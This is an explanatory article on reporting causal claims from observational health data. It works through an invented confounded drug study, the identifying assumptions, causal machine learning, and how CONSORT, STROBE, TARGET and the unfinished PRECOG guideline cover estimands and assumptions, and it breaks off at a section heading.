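# Reporting guidelines for causal claims from observational data, and their extension to causal machine learning

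## Why causal claims from observational data need their own reporting

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a research article must state. Experts usually agree on the items together, and medical journals ask authors to follow the checklist for their kind of study, such as CONSORT for randomised trials or STROBE for observational studies. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment. Observational data, such as hospital records, insurance claims and disease registries, cover treatments that the researchers did not assign. Researchers use both kinds of data to ask whether a treatment works, but readers need much more information before believing an answer from observational data, and some of that information is not in the data.

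Many researchers now also use causal machine learning, which adapts machine learning to estimate the effects of treatments instead of only predicting outcomes. They face the same difficulty, but it is harder to see. An invented example shows it using only division.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital group has records of 10,000 patients with the same disease, which is severe in 4,000 and mild in 6,000. Doctors gave a certain drug mostly to patients with severe disease, and the records show who died.

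| Patients | Took the drug | Died | Did not take it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (4,000) | 3,200 | 960 (30%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Mild (6,000) | 1,200 | 48 (4%) | 4,800 | 240 (5%) |
| All (10,000) | 4,400 | 1,008 (22.9%) | 5,600 | 560 (10.0%) |

Among both severe and mild patients, those who took the drug died less often than those who did not. Yet the drug looks harmful in the bottom row, where 22.9% of treated patients died, compared with 10.0% of untreated patients. The reversal comes entirely from who took the drug. Severe patients made up 73% of the treated group but only 14% of the untreated group, and they die far more often whether or not they take the drug.

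Severity is a confounder here because it affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) describes the same pattern with aspirin. Suppose aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, but doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk of cardiovascular death, so aspirin users die 1.5 times as often as non-users. A physician who relied only on the raw comparison would wrongly withhold aspirin from her patients.

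Splitting the drug table by severity fixes the problem only if severity is its only cause. The records may lack something else that doctors saw at the bedside and that also affects who dies, and the table can't show whether they do.

### Potential outcomes, and what a study is trying to learn

To define what "the drug works" means for one patient, let A be 1 if the patient took the drug and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the drug, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The drug has an effect on this patient if Y(1) and Y(0) differ. Researchers can hardly ever learn the effect on an individual, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so they observe only one of the two outcomes.

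Averages are more tractable. The average effect of the drug on the risk of death, across the whole population, is

Pr[Y(1) = 1] − Pr[Y(0) = 1]

This compares the same 10,000 people in two situations, one where all of them take the drug and one where none do. The crude comparison is a different object:

Pr[Y = 1 | A = 1] − Pr[Y = 1 | A = 0]

The vertical bar means "among", so this expression compares two different groups of people, the 4,400 who took the drug and the 5,600 who did not. In the introductory tutorial *How do causal assumptions work?*, Labrecque (2026) treats the causal assumptions as the conditions under which the two expressions are equal.

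An average effect can also be zero when a treatment changes the outcome for many individuals. Hernán and Robins imagine a family of twenty Greek gods in which ten would die if everyone received a heart transplant and ten would die if no one did. The average effect is zero, but the transplant would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. So a claim about "the effect of the drug" is incomplete unless it specifies the population and the comparison.

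Statisticians therefore distinguish the estimand, the estimator and the estimate. The estimand is the quantity a study sets out to learn, such as the difference between the risk of death if all 10,000 patients had taken the drug and the risk if none had. (The effect among the patients who actually took it is another estimand, and its value may differ.) The estimator is the method of calculation, and the estimate is the resulting number. One estimator subtracts the death rate of the untreated from that of the treated, which gives an estimated rise of 12.9 percentage points. Another compares patients within each of the two severity groups and averages the differences, which gives a negative estimate. Analysts using either estimator might report their result as the effect of the drug on mortality.

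More data would not remove the bias in the crude estimator. With ten million patients in the same proportions, it would return the same 12.9 points with a much narrower confidence interval. Ordinary statistical reporting concentrates on sampling error, which shrinks as studies grow, but bias from confounding does not. People are most likely to forget about confounding when they work with very large health databases.

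### Why a coin toss settles the matter

Randomisation deals with confounders by making the groups interchangeable, and Hernán and Robins explain this with a mix-up. Researchers toss a coin for each person to form a white group and a grey group. They treat the white group, of whom 30% die, and give the grey group a placebo, of whom 60% die. Now suppose the assistants had misread the instructions and treated the grey group instead. The researchers would still expect 30% deaths among the treated and 60% among the untreated, because nothing but a coin separates the people in one group from the people in the other. The groups are exchangeable:

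Pr[Y(a) = 1 | A = 1] = Pr[Y(a) = 1 | A = 0], for a = 1 and for a = 0

This condition means that the treated and the untreated would have had the same risk of death if both had taken the drug or if neither had. A coin toss that assigns treatment cannot depend on a person's potential outcomes because these, like their genes, exist before the toss. If a coin had decided who took the drug in the invented example, about 40% of each group would have been severe cases. The groups would also have matched, on average, in smoking, frailty, income and every unrecorded trait, and no other method provides a match on unrecorded traits.

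Randomization balances the groups only on average, so a small trial can end up with unbalanced groups by chance, and patients who drop out or do not follow their assigned treatment can undo that balance. Labrecque points out that trials rest on the same assumptions as observational studies, though trialists can much more easily convince readers that the assumptions hold.

A trial may also randomize different patients with different probabilities. Suppose severe patients receive the drug with probability 80% and mild patients with probability 20%. Severe patients would again be overrepresented in the treated group and the crude comparison would again mislead, but within each severity level the treated and the untreated would be exchangeable. Apart from chance variation, this trial would produce the table above.

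A sound experiment and the prescribing habits of several hundred doctors can produce the same table of results. A reader of the trial can trust the comparison within severity groups because the protocol describes how treatment was randomized. A reader of the hospital study has only the authors' reasons for thinking that, among patients of equal severity, the doctors' choices were unrelated to prognosis. Hernán and Robins call this an assumption external to the data. Without it, the figures in their example are compatible with a treatment that helps, harms or does nothing. The article therefore has to justify the assumption, which a list of numbers, methods and confidence intervals does not do.

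### The three identifying assumptions

Epidemiologists usually name three conditions, called identifying assumptions, under which observational data can reveal a causal effect. Below, L stands for the measured confounders, which in the example means only severity.

**Consistency.** Y = Y(a) for every patient with A = a.

A treated patient's recorded outcome has to be their potential outcome under the treatment being studied. This can fail if "took the drug" covers both patients who finished the course and patients who stopped after two days. The 30% death rate among treated severe patients then mixes two treatments and need not equal the risk under a full course. The untreated group can have the same problem, since "no drug" might mean standard care in one hospital and no treatment at all in another.

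Some exposures are too vague to have potential outcomes. Hernán and Robins give the example of a 20-kilogram weight gain. A man who gains the weight by giving up exercise may have a fatal heart attack that he would have avoided had he gained it by eating more, so "the effect of weight gain" has no single value. Hernán and Robins consider a definition precise enough when experts agree that no meaningful vagueness remains, though later research may prove the experts wrong. One person's treatment must also not affect other people's outcomes, a condition that fails for anything contagious. Many authors combine this condition with consistency and call the pair the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA).

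**Exchangeability.** Y(a) ⊥ A | L, for a = 1 and a = 0.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among patients with the same values of the measured variables, treatment must be independent of the potential outcomes, an assumption also called no unmeasured confounding. Suppose doctors withheld the drug from severe patients who were too frail to tolerate it, and the records don't include frailty. Then the 40% death rate among the 800 untreated severe patients partly reflects frailty, and the drug may do less than the table suggests, or nothing.

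Nobody can check this assumption against the data, because a check would need the death rate that those 800 patients would have had on the drug, which they did not take. Hernán and Robins call verification "logically impossible". Measuring more variables makes the assumption more plausible but does not test it. Analysts often reweight their patients until the treated and untreated groups look alike and then show the match in a table, which is easy to over-read. According to *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a guide to software for such analyses, such a match shows similarity on the measured variables only, and no software package can establish the assumptions.

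**Positivity.** 0 < Pr[A = 1 | L = l] < 1, for every value l that occurs in the population.

Every kind of patient in the study must have had some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it. In the example, severe patients had an 80% chance of getting the drug and mild patients had a 20% chance, so the condition holds. If doctors had given the drug to all 4,000 severe patients, there would be no untreated severe patients to compare them with.

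A regression model will often return an estimate even when some kinds of patients were never treated. Labrecque describes a hypothetical prenatal programme that only tertiary (specialist) hospitals have adopted, where it has no effect on newborn deaths. A regression that adjusts for hospital type reports an effect of zero, and a reader would take this to apply to all hospitals, although the data contain no information about the programme's effect in the others. Analysts can look for this problem by counting treated and untreated patients of each kind, which is easy with two severity levels and much harder with two hundred variables.

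Together the assumptions convert an unobservable risk into an observable one. Take the risk of death had everyone taken the drug. It is an average over severity groups:

Pr[Y(1) = 1] = Σ Pr[Y(1) = 1 | L = l] × Pr[L = l]

Exchangeability allows the analyst to replace the risk among all patients at severity l with the risk among treated patients at severity l, and positivity ensures that there are some. Consistency then allows the analyst to replace Y(1) with the recorded outcome Y, which gives

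Pr[Y(1) = 1] = Σ Pr[Y = 1 | A = 1, L = l] × Pr[L = l]

Every quantity on the right is in the table, and the same steps work for Y(0), giving a risk of 14.4% with the drug and 19.0% without it. If any one of the assumptions fails, the calculation can still be done, but the result no longer means what the author claims.

Lists of assumptions vary, and Labrecque adds a fourth, no measurement error, using the prenatal example to show how much such error can matter. The programme's true effect is 0.3 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. If the data file records the wrong programme status for ten of the fifty hospitals in each group, the apparent effect falls to 0.18. If hospitals also misclassify some newborn deaths as stillbirths, 5% of them in programme hospitals and 10% elsewhere, it falls to 0.09.

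Hernán and Robins describe the conditions for causal inference from observational data as often "heroic", but observational studies can still be useful. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, compared trials with observational studies designed to imitate a trial. The review concluded with "cautious optimism" about the close imitations, though it still considered trials the gold standard. This is some reason to take a well-argued observational claim seriously, but it is little help to readers who can't tell whether the study they are reading imitates a trial closely.

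### What causal machine learning adds

Ordinary machine learning can use patients' characteristics to predict who is likely to develop diabetes, but not how a patient's risk would change on an antidiabetic drug. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) explains that causal machine learning estimates that change. In many of its methods, the analyst first trains models for intermediate quantities, such as the probability that a patient with given characteristics gets the treatment. These are called nuisance models because they are needed only to estimate the effect. The analyst then combines their predictions into an estimate of the effect, often a separate one for each kind of patient. The invented drug doesn't require these methods, since a table with two rows is enough. But real health records may hold thousands of variables along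 with scans and doctors' notes, and the analyst rarely knows in advance how all of these relate to the outcome. Flexible models can learn the relationships, but they need data from many more patients.

Researchers use observational data partly because they need large numbers of patients and trials are expensive. Trials also often leave out the people a doctor most wants to know about, such as pregnant women or patients with rare diseases, and they tend to miss uncommon side effects and results that take years to appear. Some treatments are not suited to randomisation. Feuerriegel and colleagues mention a study that applied causal machine learning to existing records to find out whether admitting people to hospital changes their risk of suicide, because randomising admission is typically impossible. Such records keep growing, and *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and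 colleagues, 2026) describes them as a possible bridge between trials and everyday care.

None of this relaxes the assumptions, which Feuerriegel and colleagues say apply whichever method the analyst uses. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the same conditions for a newer generation of large pretrained models that estimate effects. Flexible models can also make a violation harder to notice. In an example from Tjandra and colleagues, infections spread within a hospital, and an infected patient's room number may predict who falls ill next. A model that searches for predictive variables will use the room number, and an analyst without clinical knowledge may mistake it for a cause or for a sign that some patients respond better to treatment. The room number is predictive because one patient's infection reaches another, which breaks the assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect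 others' outcomes. Tjandra and colleagues conclude that causal machine learning on observational data produces hypotheses, which trials or known biology then have to test. Some epidemiologists would find that too strict for questions no trial will address, but it seems about right as a default for a reader who has only the article to go on.

### What a reporting guideline can and cannot do

According to the EQUATOR Network, which maintains the main catalogue of health reporting guidelines, a guideline gives authors a minimum list of information to report so that readers can understand a study, researchers can repeat it and doctors can use it to make decisions (*What is a reporting guideline?*). Morrison and Lagisz (2026) argue in *Ten simple rules for developing a reporting appraisal tool* that such lists matter because readers "cannot see what authors do not report". They also stress that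 complete reporting is different from sound method.

In the drug example, an author could fully describe the hospital group, the eligibility rules, the number of patients, the missing data and the confidence interval, and still wrongly conclude that the drug raises mortality by 12.9 points. Another author might do the right analysis but describe it in one opaque sentence, leaving readers no way to know that it was right.

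People often confuse how well a study is reported with how good it is. According to *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, many researchers have used adherence to a checklist to measure how well authors report, and some have wrongly used it to measure the quality of the study. The developers of newer guidelines try to prevent this. TARGET is a 21-item checklist for observational studies that emulate a trial, and *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* explicitly warns against using it to score quality or risk of bias. A companion article, *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, says the checklist may also improve methods by making investigators consider questions they might have skipped. That is plausible, since authors have to think about confounders before they can name them.

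Complete reporting makes criticism possible. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* argues that readers can judge the quality of a trial only if authors fully describe its design, conduct, analysis and results. For causal claims from observational data, authors need to describe more. Didelez, in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, argues that a causal analysis will struggle to convince anyone without an explicit definition of the causal target and a formal statement of the assumptions that link it to the data. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Claim causality with clarity*, also want the reasoning behind the choice of confounders, and sensitivity analyses, which calculate how the result would change if an assumption were wrong.

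How authors word their assumptions matters as much as whether they mention them. "We adjusted for confounders" gives readers nothing to dispute. Labrecque recommends stating each assumption in the language of the study. For the drug, that might read: "We assume that, among patients of the same severity, doctors' decisions to prescribe were unrelated to the patients' chances of survival." A specialist who knows that doctors avoid this drug in patients with failing kidneys can then dispute the assumption and work out whether the error would make the drug look better or worse.

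In 2024, Feuerriegel and colleagues called for consensus checklists for causal machine learning, arguing that the existing ones dealt with predictive models or with real-world evidence in general. Writing such a checklist raises a problem that mostly did not arise with CONSORT, the checklist for randomized trials. Trialists know how they generated their random sequence, so they can report it as a fact. The investigators in the drug study believe, but do not know, that severity was the only thing guiding the doctors. A checklist can at most get them to report that belief and their reasons for it, which may be good or bad.

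## What existing reporting guidelines cover

CONSORT is the natural model for such a checklist. It was first published in 1996 and has been revised three times, most recently in 2025.

### How experts make a guideline

Developers of health guidelines usually review the literature, survey experts, hold a consensus meeting and sometimes run a pilot. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this for the latest revision. They drew up a list of possible changes from published comments on the 2010 version, a database they built of evidence on bias in randomised trials, and recommendations from people who had led several CONSORT extensions, which are supplementary checklists for particular kinds of trial or data.

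They put the list to a Delphi survey, in which the same people answer a questionnaire several times and can revise their answers after seeing how others responded. The three rounds had 317, 303 and 290 participants. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with including each item, and could comment or propose new items. They included 198 statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists, 58 clinicians, 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives, with some people in more than one group. So the checklist probably reflects what methodologists want to know more than what clinicians or patients want to know.

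Thirty invited experts then met online for two days in March 2023 and discussed every new or modified item. When they disagreed, they held anonymous polls, but these were advisory and the organisers had set no threshold for consensus. A smaller group settled the wording in Oxford the next month and sent the draft back to the thirty experts to confirm. Five journals published the result in April 2025, more than five years after the project's first meeting.

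Some developers also test a draft guideline before publishing it. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs*, a register of unfinished projects, lists two teams that planned to do this, one working on reports of brain-wave recordings and the other on statistical studies of publications. Hopewell and colleagues describe no pilot. They may not have needed one, since authors had used CONSORT for decades and published many complaints about it. A pilot would matter more for a checklist for causal assumptions, because nobody has that kind of experience with one.

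### What a reader can infer from a CONSORT report

CONSORT 2025 has 30 items, and a handful of them cover how the trialists randomised. Under item 17a, authors report who generated the random sequence and how. Readers need to know the method because, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, some trialists have used "random" for alternating between treatments, or for assigning patients by hospital number or date of birth. A doctor who knows that patients born on even dates get the drug can decide not to enrol a frail patient with an even birth date, and frailty then becomes a confounder.

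Item 17b covers restrictions on the random sequence, such as blocks. In a block of eight, four patients get the drug and four do not, in random order. This keeps the groups equal in size, but a recruiter who knows the block size and sees the first four patients in a block get the drug knows that the next four will not. In a study of 179 trials without blinding, small blocks were associated with tampering.

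Item 18 covers how the trialists hid the allocation sequence until each patient was enrolled. For example, one team lined opaque envelopes with aluminium foil so that nobody could read the allocation against a bright light, wrote the participant's name on each envelope before opening it, and filmed the sealed envelopes so that a second researcher could check them. Item 19 covers whether the people enrolling patients had access to the sequence.

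If a report answers all of these questions well, a reader can infer that nobody was able to steer particular patients into particular groups, and therefore that the groups differed only by chance when the trial began. The reader can infer this property, called exchangeability, without knowing anything about the disease. The trialists don't have to state it as an assumption, because they describe the procedure that justifies it.

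The table of patients' characteristics at the start of the trial (item 25) therefore means something different from what it would in an observational study. The CONSORT explanation advises trialists not to test whether the groups differ significantly in these characteristics, because after proper randomisation any difference is due to chance. In the invented drug study, the same table would show that 73% of treated patients had severe disease, compared with 14% of the others, and that difference should worry a reader.

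Several other items cover what happens after allocation, including who did not know which patients got which treatment (20a), how many patients dropped out of each group and why (22b), and which patients were included in each analysis (21b). If analysts exclude patients who stopped taking the drug, they no longer compare the randomised groups. The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every randomised patient in their assigned group.

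Trial reports often omit these details. In a representative sample of trials from 2000, 21% reported an adequate method of generating the sequence, and in later samples the share was mostly between 30% and 40%. Among more than 176,000 trials, the share that reported hiding the sequence rose from 5.1% in 1966–90 to 19.3% in 2010–18. These figures don't show how much of any improvement is due to checklists. An omission doesn't prove that a trial was badly conducted, since the protocols of some trials show that the investigators hid the sequence properly but didn't mention it in the article.

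None of the 30 items mentions an estimand. Readers can infer most of it from the eligibility criteria, treatment descriptions, outcome definition and the list of who was in the analysis. This works fairly well in a trial because comparing the groups as randomised estimates the effect of being assigned the drug. That may differ from the effect of taking the drug if many patients stop.

### STROBE and the invented drug study

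*The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement* (von Elm, Altman and colleagues, 2007) covers three kinds of observational study. Cohort studies follow people over time, case-control studies compare people who have a disease with people who don't, and cross-sectional studies examine a group of people at one moment. Von Elm and colleagues wrote it partly because authors often did not explain how they had chosen the confounders they adjusted for.

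STROBE has 22 items, several of which are relevant to causal claims. The table below paraphrases those items from *The STROBE reporting checklist*, which the EQUATOR Network publishes, and adds answers that an author of the invented drug study might give.

| Item | What authors report | An author's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Objectives | "We examined the association between the drug and death." |
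| 7 | Definitions of exposures, outcomes and potential confounders | "Exposure was any recorded prescription. Potential confounders were severity, age and sex." |
| 9 | Efforts to address bias | "We took all deaths from the national register, so we counted them in the same way for both groups." |
| 12a | Statistical methods, including control for confounding | "We used logistic regression." |
| 12e, 17 | Any sensitivity analyses | "Excluding patients with missing data did not change the results." |
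| 16a | Unadjusted and adjusted estimates, with the confounders and why the authors chose them | "We adjusted for variables that changed the odds ratio by at least 10%." |
| 19 | Limitations, with the direction and size of any potential bias | "Some confounding may remain. Doctors favoured sicker patients, so it would make the drug look slightly worse than it is." |
| 20 | A cautious interpretation | "The drug was associated with lower mortality, but readers should treat this with caution." |

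The author has met the checklist's requirements without saying whose mortality the drug lowers, or compared with what. In the invented table, the drug lowers the risk of death by an average of 4.6 percentage points across all 10,000 patients and 7.5 points among the 4,400 who took it. The author reports an adjusted odds ratio, which is neither of these quantities.

The author has not stated any identifying assumptions either. They could give all these answers without assuming that, among patients of the same severity, age and sex, prescribing was unrelated to prognosis. Consistency is in doubt because "any recorded prescription" covers both patients who took two tablets and patients who finished the course, but the definition is clear enough for item 7. The table of patients' characteristics (item 14a) may not establish positivity. Such a table usually presents one variable at a time, so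 it can show that both groups included women, severe cases and people over 80 without showing whether both included severely ill women over 80.

Item 19 comes closest to what a reader needs to assess a causal claim, because the author must state the direction and size of the bias. In this case the author has probably got the direction wrong. If doctors withheld the drug from severe patients who were too frail for it, the remaining confounding makes the drug look better than it is. A reader can't easily catch the mistake, because the author reports a conclusion about the bias but not the beliefs about prescribing behind it.

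*Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* (Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues, 2007), the checklist's companion article, goes further than the checklist. It advises authors to choose confounders using knowledge of causal relations, or explicit assumptions about them, and warns that an adjusted result is not necessarily the causal part of an association. But its first example of good reporting for item 16a is a study whose authors kept the variables that changed the odds ratio by 10%, the same rule as in the invented answer.

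An analyst can't use the 10% rule to distinguish a confounder from a consequence of the treatment. Vandenbroucke and colleagues provide an example in their discussion of matching. In vitro fertilisation raises the risk that a baby dies around birth, because it leads to more multiple births and more babies of low birth weight. An analyst who applied the 10% rule might well find that birth weight changes the odds ratio and adjust for it, which would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure. The analyst can't learn from the odds ratios alone that fertilisation affects birth weight.

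The article's example for item 12e is a study of oral contraceptives in which 25.7% of the patients who had died lacked sufficient data, compared with 3.4% of those who had survived. The investigators recalculated the result under two extreme scenarios, assuming first that all the pill users with missing data had taken second-generation pills, and then that they had all taken third-generation pills. This is a sensible check for missing data, but it doesn't address confounding. Under item 17, the article does include a table showing how an unmeasured confounder would change a result. However, authors only have to report the sensitivity analyses they did, so they don't have to do this one or any other.

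STROBE's limited coverage of causal claims is partly understandable, because many observational studies only describe how common a disease is. A survey of asthma in schoolchildren, for example, does not need an exchangeability assumption. This seems a good reason to put causal items in a separate checklist or an extension instead of the core STROBE checklist. TARGET, the checklist for studies that emulate a trial, includes the estimand and the identifying assumptions, but it covers only that design.

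### Revisions and extensions of STROBE

The core STROBE Statement has not changed since 2007. Its EQUATOR Network record, which the network's staff updated in June 2026, lists drafts from 2004 and 2005 but no revision after the published version. CONSORT has been revised twice in the same period.

The record lists nearly twenty extensions to STROBE, on subjects that include genetic association, nutrition, newborn infection and sports injuries. The 2025 extension, STROBE-Equity, covers how authors report on health equity in observational research. It may well change whom authors describe and how, but it doesn't address causal identification. The record lists none from 2026.

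A few of the older extensions are more relevant. RECORD (2015) covers studies that use routinely collected health data, and RECORD-PE (2018) adapts it to research on the effects of medicines. Recommendations from 2017 cover propensity scores, which are estimates of each patient's probability of getting the treatment. STROBE-MR (2021), the most relevant, covers Mendelian randomisation, in which researchers use inherited genetic variants in place of random assignment. Authors who follow it state the conditions under which the variants can serve that purpose. This is a useful precedent because editors and epidemiologists have already accepted a STROBE extension that includes causal assumptions, though only for a single design.

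### Machine learning as treatment, predictor and estimator

Machine learning can enter a medical study in three places, and a guideline written for one is not much help with the others.

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of CONSORT, covers randomised trials of interventions that include a machine learning system. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a review of nursing research, describes a hypothetical trial of an alert that flags older inpatients at risk of delirium so that nurses can start preventive measures. Researchers randomise wards to the alert or to usual care and compare how many patients aged 65 or over develop delirium before discharge. According to the review, CONSORT-AI concentrates on the system's intended use, users, inputs and outputs, and on how people interact with it.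 This makes sense because the treatment is the alert together with what the nurses do about it. The analysis need not involve machine learning, since exchangeability comes from the randomisation and a regression that allows for the grouping of patients into wards is enough.

Much more often, researchers use machine learning to predict who will fall ill. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins and colleagues, 2024) is the reporting guideline for this work. Its 27 items apply to prediction models built with either regression or machine learning, and it replaces a 2015 version. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (Pollard, Sounack and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a related guideline on the code that accompanies such models.

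Readers can misuse a prediction model as a causal one even when it is perfectly reported. *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts* gives the example of an equation that predicts kidney failure partly from the ratio of albumin to creatinine. Entering a lower ratio for a patient would probably give a wrong estimate of how much treatment would help, because the equation describes how risk differs between patients, which may not be how one patient's risk changes when a doctor intervenes. Likewise, a model trained on the invented hospital's records without the severity column would correctly rate people on the drug as more likely to die. A doctor who stopped the drug for this reason would be making a mistake, and checking the model's accuracy would not reveal it.

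Prediction models can still be useful without being causal. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) call the claim that non-causal models may be futile or even harmful overstated. They argue that such models aim instead to estimate a person's probability of the outcome from characteristics that may or may not be causes. This seems right, since a ward manager deciding whom to watch overnight needs only that probability.

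The third place is causal machine learning, where the algorithm is used to calculate the effect. Kosmidis and colleagues searched eight sources for nursing and midwifery studies from 2015 to mid-2026 and included fifteen. Machine learning was part of the effect estimation in five of them and part of the intervention in the other ten. The numbers are small partly because the reviewers included only studies with a clear causal estimand and a strategy for identifying it.

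No finished guideline is specific to causal machine learning. An author who runs a causal forest (an algorithm that estimates how a treatment's effect varies between patients) on the drug records could follow STROBE for the study and borrow from TRIPOD+AI for the algorithm, but the article would have no obvious place for the exchangeability assumption. The parts borrowed from TRIPOD+AI could also mislead readers, because a model can predict deaths accurately and still estimate the drug's effect badly. Researchers can check a predicted death against what happened to the patient, but they never observe the drug's effect directly.

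### PRECOG, the guideline that has not appeared

Xu, Guo and colleagues noticed the gap early. Their *Protocol for the development of a reporting guideline* (2022) announced PRECOG, the Prediction of Counterfactuals Guideline, which was to cover models that learn at least in part from observational data to predict what would happen to an individual under different treatments. They were worried about the kind of error seen with the kidney equation, which they call one of the most common mistakes with prediction models.

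The group planned five stages. Its core members, who had been meeting every other week since September 2021, would bring in outside advisers and review the literature. There was little to build on. An earlier review had screened nearly 5,000 papers on causal methods for such predictions and identified 13 key ones. Next would come an online Delphi survey without separate rounds, in which participants could see a running summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The group wanted at least 60 participants from fields including causal inference, epidemiology, computer science and ethics. The last two stages were writing the guideline and publishing it. The group expected to finish everything except publication in a year.

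According to the protocol, the checklist would have drawn on TRIPOD and on PATH, a statement about how treatment effects vary among participants in randomised trials. The group recognised that merging the two would not be enough, because PATH relies on randomisation, whereas authors using PRECOG might have only observational data and would then have to justify their causal claims.

They also wanted to supplement the measures that TRIPOD recommends for predictions with measures suited to effects. Their example is the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects, which measures how far the estimated effects on individuals are from the true ones. Nobody knows the true effects outside simulated data, so researchers working with hospital records could not calculate it directly. A pilot of the checklist should find items like this, which most users can't satisfy.

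The year planned for PRECOG ended by mid-2023. Feuerriegel and colleagues were still calling for a checklist in 2024, and the EQUATOR Network's register still listed PRECOG as under development in August 2026. No finished version seems to have appeared.

The delay alone doesn't mean the group has given up, because such projects often overrun. The same register still includes the guideline on brain-wave recordings, which its developers had hoped to publish in 2023. But four years is a long time in this field. Two machine learning projects that joined the register in 2026 could have taken over the task, but neither has causal effects as its stated subject. SaML concerns machine learning on national health surveys with complex sampling, and AI4HM is a template for the protocols of observational studies that use artificial intelligence.

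Even a finished PRECOG would not cover all of causal machine learning. It addresses predictions for individuals, but many analysts use machine learning only to fit nuisance models and then report a single average effect. They also need to describe how they trained those models and what they assumed.

### A four-part proposal

Authors who want guidance now can use a short proposal by Wang and colleagues, written for clinical neuroscience. Treatments in that field are often hard to define. For example, a variable recording whether a patient had brain stimulation leaves out most of what might matter about the stimulation. Wang and colleagues also criticise an earlier attempt to establish a causal basis for brain connectivity research, because it never clearly defined the effect of interest, and the confounders it considered were mostly measurement artefacts and omitted variables such as age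 and sex.

They propose that authors report four things:

1. The causal question and the reasoning behind the causal model, which authors can draw as a diagram. This includes the type of study, the treatment, the outcome, the effect of interest (such as the ATE or ATT), the choice of confounders, and any confounders that the authors know about but could not measure, with the assumptions made about them.
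2. All the assumptions needed for a causal interpretation, and whether they are reasonable for this study.
3. The statistical approach and the size of the estimated effect.
4. Sensitivity analyses, both for meaningful violations of the assumptions and for different estimation algorithms.

The invented drug study would fail on the first two points. To meet them, its author would have to choose between the average effect in all 10,000 patients and the effect in those who took the drug, and say whether it is reasonable to believe that severity, age and sex account for the doctors' decisions. If the author knew that the records lacked frailty, they would have to say so and state what they assumed about it. Such an assumption is much harder to state vaguely than a general warning that some confounding may remain.

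Wang and colleagues label the third point of their proposal "causal estimand", but it covers the estimator and the estimate, while the first point covers the estimand. A Delphi panel would probably have caught this, but the proposal had three authors and did not go through one. It also contains little on machine learning beyond the suggestion to compare algorithms. An author could follow it fully without reporting how they tuned their models, or whether they trained them on the same patients they used to estimate effects.

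In the table below, the guidelines that cover machine learning in the most detail are for studies that either don't need identifying assumptions or satisfy them through randomisation.

| Guideline | Estimand | Identifying assumptions | Sensitivity analysis | Machine learning detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 | No item, but readers can assemble most of it from several | No item, but items 17a to 19 document the randomisation that justifies exchangeability | Yes, if done (21d, 28) | None |
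| STROBE (2007) | No item | No item, only confounders and why the authors chose them (7, 16a) | Yes, if done (12e, 17) | None |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | As in CONSORT | As in CONSORT | As in CONSORT | Yes, for a system on trial as the treatment |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Not applicable to prediction | Not applicable to prediction | Not applicable to causal assumptions | Yes, for a prediction model |
| PRECOG (unfinished) | Planned, for effects on individuals | Planned, with a justification for causal claims | Not mentioned in the protocol | Planned |
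| Wang and colleagues (proposal) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for assumptions and algorithms | Only the comparison of algorithms |

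## Reporting an observational study as an imitated trial

The drug study could meet STROBE's requirements without naming an effect or an assumption. TARGET, the checklist for observational studies that imitate a trial, makes this much harder. It requires authors to describe the hypothetical trial their study imitates, and it is the closest existing model for a standard on causal claims.

### The trial that nobody ran

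In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of a randomised trial, called the target trial, that would answer their question. They then imitate each part of the protocol as closely as their data allow. They usually go back and forth between the two steps because, for example, they can't imitate a trial that measures pain if the hospital records don't include it.

An observational study can't fully imitate a trial because doctors and patients chose the treatments. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* describes this as the only unavoidable difference between a target trial and its emulation. Researchers control the rest, including who is eligible and when follow-up starts, and often make avoidable mistakes. According to *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, 70% of 200 sampled observational drug studies had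 at least one bias that came from the investigators' design.

*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. An observational study compared women already taking it with women who were not, and found less coronary heart disease among the users. A later randomised trial found more heart disease among women assigned to start the therapy. Other researchers reanalysed the same observational data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who did not, and found an increase similar to the trial's. The original comparison had tended to miss women whom the therapy harmed early on, because they were no longer healthy users when follow-up began.

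*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* compares the results of emulations and the trials they imitated in 106 pairs. The correlation was 0.58 across all pairs and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation most closely matched the trial. But 93% of the pairs involved drugs, so these figures are a poor guide to other treatments. Some of the researchers also presumably knew the trial's result before they began their emulation.

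### From a review of 200 studies to a checklist

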